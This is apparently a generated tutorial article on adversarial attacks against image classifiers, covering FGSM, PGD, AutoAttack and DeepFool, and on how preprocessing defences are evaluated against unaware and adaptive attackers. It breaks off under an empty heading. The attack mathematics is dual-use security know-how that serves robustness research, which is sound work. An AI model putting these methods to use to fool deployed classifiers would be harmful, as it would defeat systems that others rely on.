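# Standard adversarial attacks on image classifiers and the preprocessing defences against them: FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, JPEG compression, median filtering and total-variation denoising

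## Adversarial images and what the attacker is assumed to know

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. With images, the alteration is a change to the pixel values, often too small for a person to notice. In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added such a change to a photograph of a panda, and the image-recognition network GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

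The best-known methods for computing an adversarial change to an image are the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Preprocessing defences leave the classifier unchanged and clean up every image before it is classified, using tools built for other purposes, such as JPEG compression, median filtering and total-variation denoising. How well such a defence works depends a good deal on whether the attacker is unaware of it or has tuned the attack to it, and a published accuracy figure may refer to either case.

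### From pixels to a label

A colour image is a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. We call the resulting list $x$.

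A neural network turns $x$ into a label in stages. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer puts out one score per class, the logit $Z(x)_i$. A network for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, therefore has 1,000 logits. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

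$$f(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

Researchers treat $f(x)_i$ as the probability that the image belongs to class $i$. The label $c(x)$ is the class with the largest probability. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is the first class.

The loss measures how badly the output fits the correct class $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $L(f(x),y) = -\log f(x)_y$. In the example, it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the training images. This requires the gradient of the loss, a list of how fast the loss changes with each weight. Backpropagation computes the gradient efficiently by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output layer backwards.

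An attacker can use the same machinery for a different purpose: keep the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the pixels. The result, $\nabla_x L$, has 150,528 entries, one for each pixel value, and a positive entry means that raising that value a little raises the loss. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(f(x+\delta),y) \approx L(f(x),y) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}.$$

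Each term in the sum may be tiny, but the attacker can choose the sign of every $\delta_i$ so that all the terms increase the loss. With random noise, the terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel.

### Discovery and definition

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would move an image into a class of their choosing. They took photographs that AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, labelled correctly and altered them until it labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 steps in an image file. In a test on handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% correctly classified, while computed perturbations roughly sixteen times weaker reduced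 accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues then tested the digits altered to fool one network on other networks. Between 2% and 87% of the images also caused errors in the second network, depending on the pair. This effect is called transfer, and it means an attacker may be able to fool a network even when its weights are secret.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues came to the subject from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented at a conference in 2013). Their attack follows the gradient of a classifier's score while staying within a maximum distance of the original input. They demonstrated it on handwritten digits and then used it to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors.

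Let $x$ be an image with correct label $y$, let $x' = x + \delta$ be an altered copy whose values still lie between 0 and 1, and let $D$ be some measure of distance. Then $x'$ is an untargeted adversarial example if

$$c(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad D(x,x') \leq \epsilon.$$

An image $x'$ is a targeted adversarial example if it is within $\epsilon$ of the original image and $c(x') = t$ for a wrong class $t$ that the attacker chose in advance. The difference $\delta$ between the two images is the perturbation, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

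Papers differ in how they define an adversarial image. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, require only that the label change, so they compare the classifier's output with its output on the original image, not with the true label. This choice affects how many attacks count as successful. Carlini and Wagner (2016) observe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that if a classifier is right 80% of the time, an attacker who needs only a wrong answer succeeds on the other 20% of images without changing them.

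Targeted attacks are harder to carry out than untargeted ones. They are also more meaningful on ImageNet, because some of its 1,000 classes are nearly alike. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, consider an attack that turns a German shepherd into a Doberman unimpressive. Untargeted attacks are harder to defend against, because the defender must prevent every wrong label rather than just one.

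### Measuring a perturbation

Two distances dominate the literature. For a perturbation with $n$ entries,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

L2 distance is straight-line distance in $n$ dimensions. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, however many other values change.

Suppose an attacker shifts every one of the 150,528 values by 8/255, some up and some down. The L-infinity distance is 8/255, or 0.031, and the L2 distance is $\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 8/255 \approx 388 \times 0.0314 \approx 12.2$. If the attacker instead changes a single value from 0 to 1, both distances are 1. The single-value change is therefore about 12 times smaller than the first change in L2, but about 32 times larger in L-infinity. Neither distance can substitute for the other, although $\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \|\delta\|_2 \leq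 \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$ always holds.

Guo and colleagues report a third quantity, the normalized L2 dissimilarity, which divides the L2 size of the perturbation by the L2 size of the image and averages over $N$ images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\|x_k - x_k'\|_2}{\|x_k\|_2}.$$

If the pixel values in a picture have a root-mean-square of 0.5, the picture has an L2 norm of about 194, and the 8/255 pattern has a dissimilarity of 12.2/194, or 0.063. The same pattern has twice that dissimilarity on a picture half as bright.

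Perturbation sizes from different papers may not be directly comparable, because papers can differ in how they report L2 and scale pixel values. Athalye and colleagues list an "L2" budget of 0.005 for their attack on the filters of Guo's group, but they report L2 as the root-mean-square change per pixel value. For a 224 by 224 image, that is an L2 distance of about 1.9 by the formula above. Their running text gives the same budget as 0.05 and equates it with a normalized dissimilarity of 0.01. This looks like a misprint, because it would require images with a root-mean-square value of 5 on a scale that ends at 1. The panda perturbation had an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, which Goodfellow and colleagues describe as the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values. On the 0-to-1 scale, that step is 0.004.

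None of these measures matches human perception perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge when they use them. The justification for using them is that they give researchers a definite problem to solve. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that robustness to small L2 or L-infinity changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. But they think a classifier that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too.

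### The largest loss or the smallest change

An attacker with a fixed budget tries to do as much damage as possible inside it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y).$$

The fast gradient sign method and its repeated versions work this way. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the shortest way out of the correct class:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad\text{such that}\quad c(x+\delta) \neq y.$$

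The smallest successful perturbation for each image determines the accuracy at any budget $\epsilon$, which is the share of images whose smallest perturbation exceeds $\epsilon$. In practice, nobody can compute either quantity exactly for a large network. A successful attack shows only that a perturbation of a certain size is enough, and a smaller one may exist. A failed attack is weak evidence for a defence because it may have missed a perturbation that works.

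The attacker's choice of goal matters particularly for filters. Biggio and colleagues noted that an input that barely crosses the decision boundary is easy to counter, because slightly adjusting the classifier's threshold corrects the classification. They preferred to keep changing the input until the classifier was confidently wrong. A filter that slightly alters the image may have the same effect as adjusting the threshold, so an attacker who expects a filter has reason to move the input further past the boundary.

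### The defended classifier and its accuracy

Let $g$ be the preprocessing step, for instance JPEG compression followed by decompression. The defended classifier filters the image and then classifies the result, computing $f(g(x))$. The filter's output should stay close to its input, $g(x) \approx x$, or the classifier will no longer recognise ordinary pictures.

Two percentages then describe the system. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that it labels correctly with the filter on, $c(g(x)) = y$. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget, $c(g(x')) = y$. Comparing clean accuracy with the undefended classifier's accuracy shows how much the filter lowers accuracy when there is no attack. The undefended ResNet-50 in the experiments of Guo and colleagues labels 76% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, so a robust accuracy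 of 40% there would be a little over half of the original accuracy. Some authors count only the images that the classifier originally got right, which gives a higher percentage for the same result.

When several attacks are tried, the measured accuracy can depend heavily on how their results are combined. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly before any attack. One attack succeeds on images 1 to 50 and another on images 41 to 90. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, and so does their average. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image, which leaves only 10% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each image.

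Randomized filters need a further convention for counting successful attacks, because the same image may get different labels on different runs. Against one randomized defence, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabelled the image on all ten runs.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what the attacker wants, can do and knows. Studies of preprocessing defences differ most in what they assume the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues divide this into the network's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, the randomness used at test time (the actual draws or only their distribution), and query access, which may return the logits or only the top label. For a preprocessing defence, the list must also include the filter and its settings.

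| Attacker | Architecture and weights | Preprocessing | Random draws in the filter | Queries to the defended system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | knows them | does not suspect any | does not suspect any | sends none |
| Black-box | does not know the weights | may know the method, rarely the exact settings | does not know them | may send some |
| Adaptive | knows them | knows it in full | knows the distribution, not the values | can run a complete copy |

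The unaware attacker has the classifier $f$ but doesn't know that the system first applies a preprocessing filter $g$. Within a fixed perturbation budget, this attacker maximizes $L(f(x'),y)$, but the system computes $f(g(x'))$, so the attack works only if enough of the perturbation survives the filter. The adaptive attacker knows about $g$ and maximizes the loss of the full system, $L(f(g(x')),y)$, which is harder when $g$ rounds numbers or uses randomness.

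The black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient of either expression. One alternative is to attack a substitute classifier and expect the results to transfer to the target. In the version by Biggio and colleagues, the attacker collects data similar to the target's training data, labels it by querying the target where possible, and trains the substitute on it. The other alternative is to query the target many times and estimate from its outputs which changes to the image help the attack.

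The usual labels for these attackers are unreliable. Guo and colleagues use "gray-box" for the unaware attacker, who knows the network's architecture and weights but does not know that a defence is in place. In *MagNet* (2017), whose defence uses networks that reconstruct their input, the grey-box attacker knows everything about the defence except its trained parameters, which is nearly the opposite. *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) lists three incompatible definitions of the term.

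The terms "black-box" and "white-box" are also used inconsistently. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) applies "black-box" to an attacker who is completely unaware of the defence. Athalye and Carlini (2018) found in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that many papers claim "white-box" security against that same unaware attacker. The same attacker is therefore called white-box, grey-box and black-box in different papers. In *Countering Adversarial Images*, the black-box attacker computes the perturbation on a network trained on ordinary images, and the defender classifies with a different network trained on filtered ones. Interpreting a reported accuracy therefore requires checking which function the attacker differentiated.

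### Why the design of a defence counts as public

Kerckhoffs's principle, from an 1883 work by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, holds that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Ciphers follow this principle by making the algorithm public and keeping only the key secret. Carlini and colleagues apply it to classifiers, and allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. New random numbers for each image meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because anyone who knows the expected output can subtract it from the actual one to recover the vector. The quality setting of a JPEG filter is a poor key because it has only about a hundred possible values, and an attacker could prepare for all of them.

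The assumption of an unaware attacker has some practical basis. Guo and colleagues point out that in most practical settings an adversary has no direct access even to the model, and someone reusing adversarial images computed on a public network may not know that a website recompresses its uploads. But the defender cannot count on that ignorance lasting. Athalye and Carlini reply that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get round it, and that many earlier defences already withstood attackers who did not try.

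Guo's group also cite Kerckhoffs to criticise rival defences that depend on assumptions about the attack, but their own grey-box tests assume the adversary does not know about the filter.

Robust accuracy measured against an unaware attacker is still useful as an upper bound. An adaptive attacker can do everything an unaware one can, including ignore the filter, so the best adaptive attack leaves robust accuracy no higher than the unaware attack did. Testing against an unaware attacker can therefore show that a defence fails, but not that it works. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner called this attacker a "zero-knowledge adversary" and used it to show that some methods of detecting adversarial examples failed even against a weak attack. Two years later, in the guide to testing defences, they regretted not making that purpose explicit and asked other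 researchers to stop citing the paper in support of the zero-knowledge setting.

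## The fast gradient sign method and its repeated versions

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes an adversarial image from a single gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014 as a faster alternative to the search that Szegedy's group had used. The standard attacks that followed, with a fixed limit on perturbation size, repeat the same step many times.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

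The attacker looks for the largest loss within an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues replace the loss with its linear approximation around $x$, which leaves a much simpler problem:

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \leq \epsilon} \; \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each term contains only one entry of $\delta$, so the attacker can maximize the terms separately. A term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as the derivative. The adversarial image is therefore

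$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big),$$

where the sign function turns every positive entry into 1 and every negative entry into −1. The attacker then clips the result so that all values stay between 0 and 1. Before clipping, the linear approximation predicts that the loss rises by $\epsilon \sum_i |\partial L/\partial x_i|$.

Suppose three pixel values have derivatives of 0.3, −0.002 and 0.05, and the budget is 8/255. FGSM changes them by +8/255, −8/255 and +8/255. The second value hardly affects the loss, but changing it by the full 8/255 doesn't increase the L-infinity distance, which is the size of the largest change to any single value.

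FGSM takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. It requires gradients, so the attacker needs either the network's weights or a substitute network whose adversarial images transfer to it. The attacker must also choose the budget $\epsilon$ in advance. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, even when a tenth of that would be enough, so it does not find the smallest successful perturbation. Because the gradient gives the slope of the loss only at $x$, the method works well only if the loss is roughly linear over the distance $\epsilon$.

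### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the method's success with a linear score $w \cdot x$, the sum of all pixel values after multiplying each by a weight. Changing every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average absolute weight. For a 224 by 224 colour image with an average absolute weight of 0.001 and a budget of 8/255, the increase is

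$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 4.7.$$

If the score is the logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the correct class, this increase multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 110. With the same budget and average weight, the score for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels would rise by only 0.025. Choosing the signs at random changes the score very little, even on the large image. If all the weights have an absolute value of 0.001, the typical change is about 0.012, nearly 400 times smaller than the change from the computed signs.

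In this argument, the average weight stays fixed as the image grows, but in practice larger inputs often come with smaller weights. If the weights shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the effect grows with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$, and $\sqrt{n}$ is still large for photographs.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits. With a budget of 0.25, a single-layer softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This budget is a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read the altered digits because MNIST images are almost purely black and white. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a budget of 0.1 caused a convolutional maxout network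 to misclassify 87.15% of the images. This 0.1 is not on the 0-to-1 scale, because the researchers had rescaled the pixels to a standard deviation of about 0.5. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the networks were small and had no protection.

### Does near-linearity cause adversarial examples?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave almost linearly. Designers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train, but when a nearly linear function has many inputs, small changes to them can easily produce a large change in its output. Before 2014, the usual guess was that adversarial examples came from the networks' extreme non-linearity.

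This hypothesis could also explain transfer. If different networks learn roughly the same linear classifier, a perturbation aligned with one network's weights will also be aligned with another's. To test this, Goodfellow's group gave digits that fooled a maxout network to two shallow models, a softmax classifier and a radial basis function network. When the softmax classifier was also wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The radial basis function network, which responds to distance from learned centres and is far from linear, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of the cases where it was also wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity does not explain all the shared mistakes.

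Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the hypothesis directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear within small regions of input space, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed an algorithm that finds every kink on a straight line between two images. They applied it to lines from original images to FGSM images that the network misclassified.

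The lines crossed many linear regions, whereas each would lie in one region if the network were linear around the original. They usually crossed more regions than lines of the same length in random directions. In one comparison on normally trained networks, the median ratio between the two counts was 1.36, although it was 0.99 or less for a quarter of the images.

Many kinks would not matter if the slope stayed about the same across them, and plots by Goodfellow's group had already shown that the logits were only piecewise linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line, and found an average error above 250%. This is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than the number of regions, because it means the linear approximation predicts the change in the network's output badly, even on images where the attack works.

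They also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed as few as a fifth as many regions for the same change in input, so the more linear networks were more robust. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The predicted rise in the loss depends on how steep the function is, and a nearly flat function is both linear and hard to attack.

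*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) gives the hypothesis partial theoretical support. Montanari and Wu prove that, in fully connected networks with random weights, a step along the gradient reverses the sign of the output with a probability that approaches 1 as the input dimension grows, while the step becomes negligible compared with the input. Their proof needs the network to be approximately linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input. It does not cover trained networks, and it uses the gradient itself rather than its sign.

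Montanari and Wu describe two other explanations. The first is that in many high-dimensional distributions, almost every point lies close to any boundary that divides the space into two sizeable parts. This would explain why adversarial examples are common, but not why one gradient is enough to find them. The second is that classifiers rely on patterns that help predict the label but that an imperceptible change can alter, which is compatible with approximate linearity. Linearity is therefore best seen as a reason why gradient attacks work at small budgets, rather than a complete explanation of adversarial examples.

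### Repeating the step: I-FGSM

If the gradient changes along the way, the attacker can take a small step and compute it again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced this version in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* as the "basic iterative method", now usually called I-FGSM. It starts from the original image, $x_0 = x$, and repeats

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_k), y))\big\}.$$

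The step size is $\alpha$. The clipping function moves any pixel value more than $\epsilon$ from its original back to a distance of $\epsilon$, and also keeps every value within the valid pixel range. With $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0-to-255 scale, a pixel value that started at 250 may end anywhere from 242 to 255.

Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 on that scale and set the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$. For a budget of 8, this gives 10 steps, enough for a value to reach the edge of its range even if its gradient changes sign once.

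They also tried a targeted version that moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely. It subtracts the sign of the gradient of the loss for that class, $L(f(x_k), t)$, instead of adding the sign of the gradient for the correct class. Each figure in the table is the accuracy of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, on a different random sample of 102 images. Accuracy before the attack ranged from 71.6% to 85.3% across these samples, so differences of a few points mean little.

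| Budget (0-to-255 scale) | FGSM | I-FGSM | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.3% | 28.4% | 20.6% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 26.5% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 36.3% | 28.4% | 1.0% |

In a test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget but reduced it little further until the budget reached 32. Accuracy fell almost to zero only at a budget of 128, when people could no longer recognise the images either. The least-likely-class attack nearly always made the classifier miss the correct label at budgets of 8 and 16, although these results don't measure how often it produced the target class.

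The stronger attacks were easier to undo. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints and classified the photos. Among images that had confidently fooled the network at a budget of 16, photographing restored the correct label for 5.1% of the FGSM images, 60.0% of the I-FGSM images and 87.5% of the least-likely-class images. In a separate test, blurring, added noise and JPEG compression restored up to 80% to 90% of the images from the repeated attacks. An attacker facing an unexpected filter may therefore do better with FGSM, and a filter that removes most I-FGSM perturbations may remove far fewer FGSM perturbations.

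### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the repeated attack the usual test of robustness in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They call it projected gradient descent, or PGD, after a general method for optimizing a function within a limited region. The L-infinity version works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point by adding to each pixel value a number drawn uniformly from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.
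2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and change every value by $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget by moving each value to the nearest permitted one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then start again from another random point if there is time.

For L-infinity distance, the projection is the same as the clipping in I-FGSM, so PGD differs from I-FGSM mainly in its random start. For L2 distance, the attacker divides the gradient by its length before taking a step. If the total perturbation becomes longer than $\epsilon$, the projection shrinks it to length $\epsilon$ without changing its direction. Some researchers also use the name PGD when the attack starts at the original image.

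An example shows what the repetition and the random start each contribute. Suppose only one pixel value matters and the attacker may change it by up to 8 in either direction. The loss is 3 at the original value. As the value increases, the loss rises to 6 at +3, then falls steadily to 1 at +8. As the value decreases, the loss falls to 1 at −2, then climbs to 13 at −8.

At the original value, the gradient is positive, so FGSM moves to +8, where the loss is 1, lower than before the attack. I-FGSM with a step size of 1 climbs to +3 and then moves back and forth around it. The highest loss it reaches is 6, and it never gets to the higher loss on the other side. PGD reaches −8, where the loss is 13, whenever its random start is below −2, which happens in 6 cases out of 16. With five random starts, it has about a 90% chance of reaching −8.

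The problem seems to be less severe in real networks than in this example. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The attacks ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They concluded that attacks based only on gradients of the loss would probably not find much better solutions than PGD.

### Why surviving FGSM proves little

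Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD images to make it robust, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20. Even for this network, FGSM therefore overestimated accuracy under the worst attack within the budget by at least ten percentage points.

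The error can be much larger when a network has learned to resist FGSM specifically. At large budgets, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images showed no robustness against PGD. One-step attacks produce such a restricted set of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them without becoming robust to others. The problem is less severe at small budgets, where the loss is often linear enough for FGSM and PGD to find similar images.

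Mądry and colleagues also point to an impossible result in earlier work. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. But an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

The network's gradients may also have become useless while the adversarial examples remain, which is called gradient masking. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in their review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that early methods of training on adversarial images seemed to make networks robust until other researchers showed that the methods relied on gradient masking. High accuracy under FGSM may therefore come from a poor gradient or a poor step as easily as from a good defence.

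### AutoAttack, the current standard

PGD can also fail, partly because users have to choose its settings. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two common causes of failure.

Cross-entropy can make PGD fail because it is sensitive to the scale of the logits. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, multiplying all the logits by 1,000 does not change the predicted label, but it makes the probability of the first class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the loss and its gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem, and dividing its logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

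Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{Z(x)_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x)_i}{Z(x)_{\pi_1} - Z(x)_{\pi_3}},$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, it equals −0.5 both before and after the multiplication, and it becomes positive only when the label is wrong.

Their version of PGD, Auto-PGD, adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$. At set points, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. Across 43 models, the average robust accuracy with cross-entropy was 54.84% under a well-tuned PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Switching Auto-PGD to the new loss lowered the average to 48.53%, so changing the loss had a much larger effect than changing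 the step-size rule.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if it survives them all:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which searches for a small perturbation that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

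Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They recommend it as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack is still the usual test. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses it, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as the most reliable evaluation to date. The same work shows that one-step training can fail abruptly. CIFAR-10 networks trained with R-FGSM, which adds a random start to FGSM, kept 43.17% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 but 0.00% at 12/255. A related one-step method kept 30.32% at 12/255, so the larger perturbation budget alone does not explain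 the collapse.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) shortens the full test to save computing time. It leaves out FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench.

Testers who use AutoAttack still need to design an attack for the particular defence. If they run AutoAttack on the classifier without its preprocessing filter, the result applies only to an attacker who does not know about the filter. If they include a filter that rounds numbers, there may be no useful gradient for the three gradient-based attacks, which leaves only Square Attack.

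In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) criticise the reliance on a single budget. One network may be more accurate than another at 4/255 and less accurate at 8/255, so a ranking can depend on the budget the organisers chose. Seventeen defences moved by at least five places in the ranking when Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10.

They propose combining attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, which gives the accuracy at every perturbation budget at once. On 13 defences that they had not used to choose the attacks, their L2 combination matched or outperformed AutoAttack on 12, using 4,000 passes through the network compared with AutoAttack's maximum of 7,566. The best L-infinity result was 10 out of 13. The proposal dates from July 2026 and has not yet replaced AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*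 (2026) still described in September as the standard tool of RobustBench.

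## DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner: searching for the smallest change

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel an image, so they need no perturbation budget. Both normally measure the change by L2 distance. DeepFool takes a few large steps, computing each one as if the network were linear. The Carlini-Wagner attack takes thousands of small steps with a general-purpose optimizer, which requires far more computing time but usually produces an image closer to the original.

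### The shortest way to a linear boundary

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts with two classes and a linear score, $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The sign of the score determines the label, so the boundary between the classes is the set of points where the score is zero.

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, and it reaches the boundary when $w \cdot \delta = -s(x)$. Any part of $\delta$ at right angles to $w$ adds length without changing the score. The shortest solution therefore points along $w$:

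$$\delta = -\frac{s(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, $a$ and $b$, and the score is $3a + 4b - 5$. At the point (3, 4) the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The weights (3, 4) have length 5, so the smallest L2 perturbation that brings the score to zero is −20/25 × (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4 and moves the image to (0.6, 0.8).

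FGSM would change both values by the same amount. Lowering each by $\tau$ lowers the score by $7\tau$, so the attacker needs $\tau = 20/7 \approx 2.86$. The largest single change is 2.86, compared with 3.2 for the other solution, but the L2 length is 4.04 instead of 4. Each method finds the smallest change under the distance it uses. With two values the difference is small, but it grows when there are thousands of values and a few have much larger weights than the rest.

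### Curved boundaries and many classes

A neural network's score is not linear, so DeepFool replaces it with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the decision boundary of that approximation and repeats. With two classes, this is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

If the score is $x^2 - 4$ for a single value $x$ that starts at 4, the boundary is at 2. The score is 12 and the slope is 8, so the first step is −12/8 = −1.5, which moves $x$ to 2.5. The next two steps move it to 2.05 and 2.0006. The point gets closer to the boundary each time but never crosses it, so the label never changes. To cross it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, which moves $x$ to 1.96.

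With more than two classes there are several boundaries to choose from. Let $k_0$ be the network's label for the original image. For every other class $k$, DeepFool computes the difference in outputs and the difference in gradients between $k$ and $k_0$. With logits as the outputs, the estimated distance to the boundary with class $k$ is

$$d_k = \frac{|Z(x)_k - Z(x)_{k_0}|}{\|\nabla Z(x)_k - \nabla Z(x)_{k_0}\|_2}.$$

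DeepFool steps to the boundary with the smallest $d_k$, which may not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose one class trails by 2 and its gradient difference has length 1, while another trails by 5 and its gradient difference has length 5. Their boundaries are 2 and 1 away, respectively, so DeepFool steps towards the class that trails by 5. It recomputes all the distances after each step, so it may switch classes on the way.

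DeepFool also has an L-infinity version, which divides by the sum of the absolute gradient differences instead of their L2 length. It then changes every pixel value by the resulting amount, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient difference at that value. This is like an FGSM step whose size comes from the estimated distance to the boundary.

With DeepFool, the attacker cannot choose which wrong label the classifier gives, because the method always moves the image toward the nearest decision boundary. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) therefore lists DeepFool as untargeted only. The CleverHans version lets the user limit the number of classes to compare. This reduces computation on ImageNet, where a full comparison would need the gradients of all 1,000 logits at every step.

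DeepFool is a greedy algorithm that takes the best step according to its current approximation and never goes back to shorten the path. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that it may not reach the smallest perturbation.

### How small DeepFool's perturbations are

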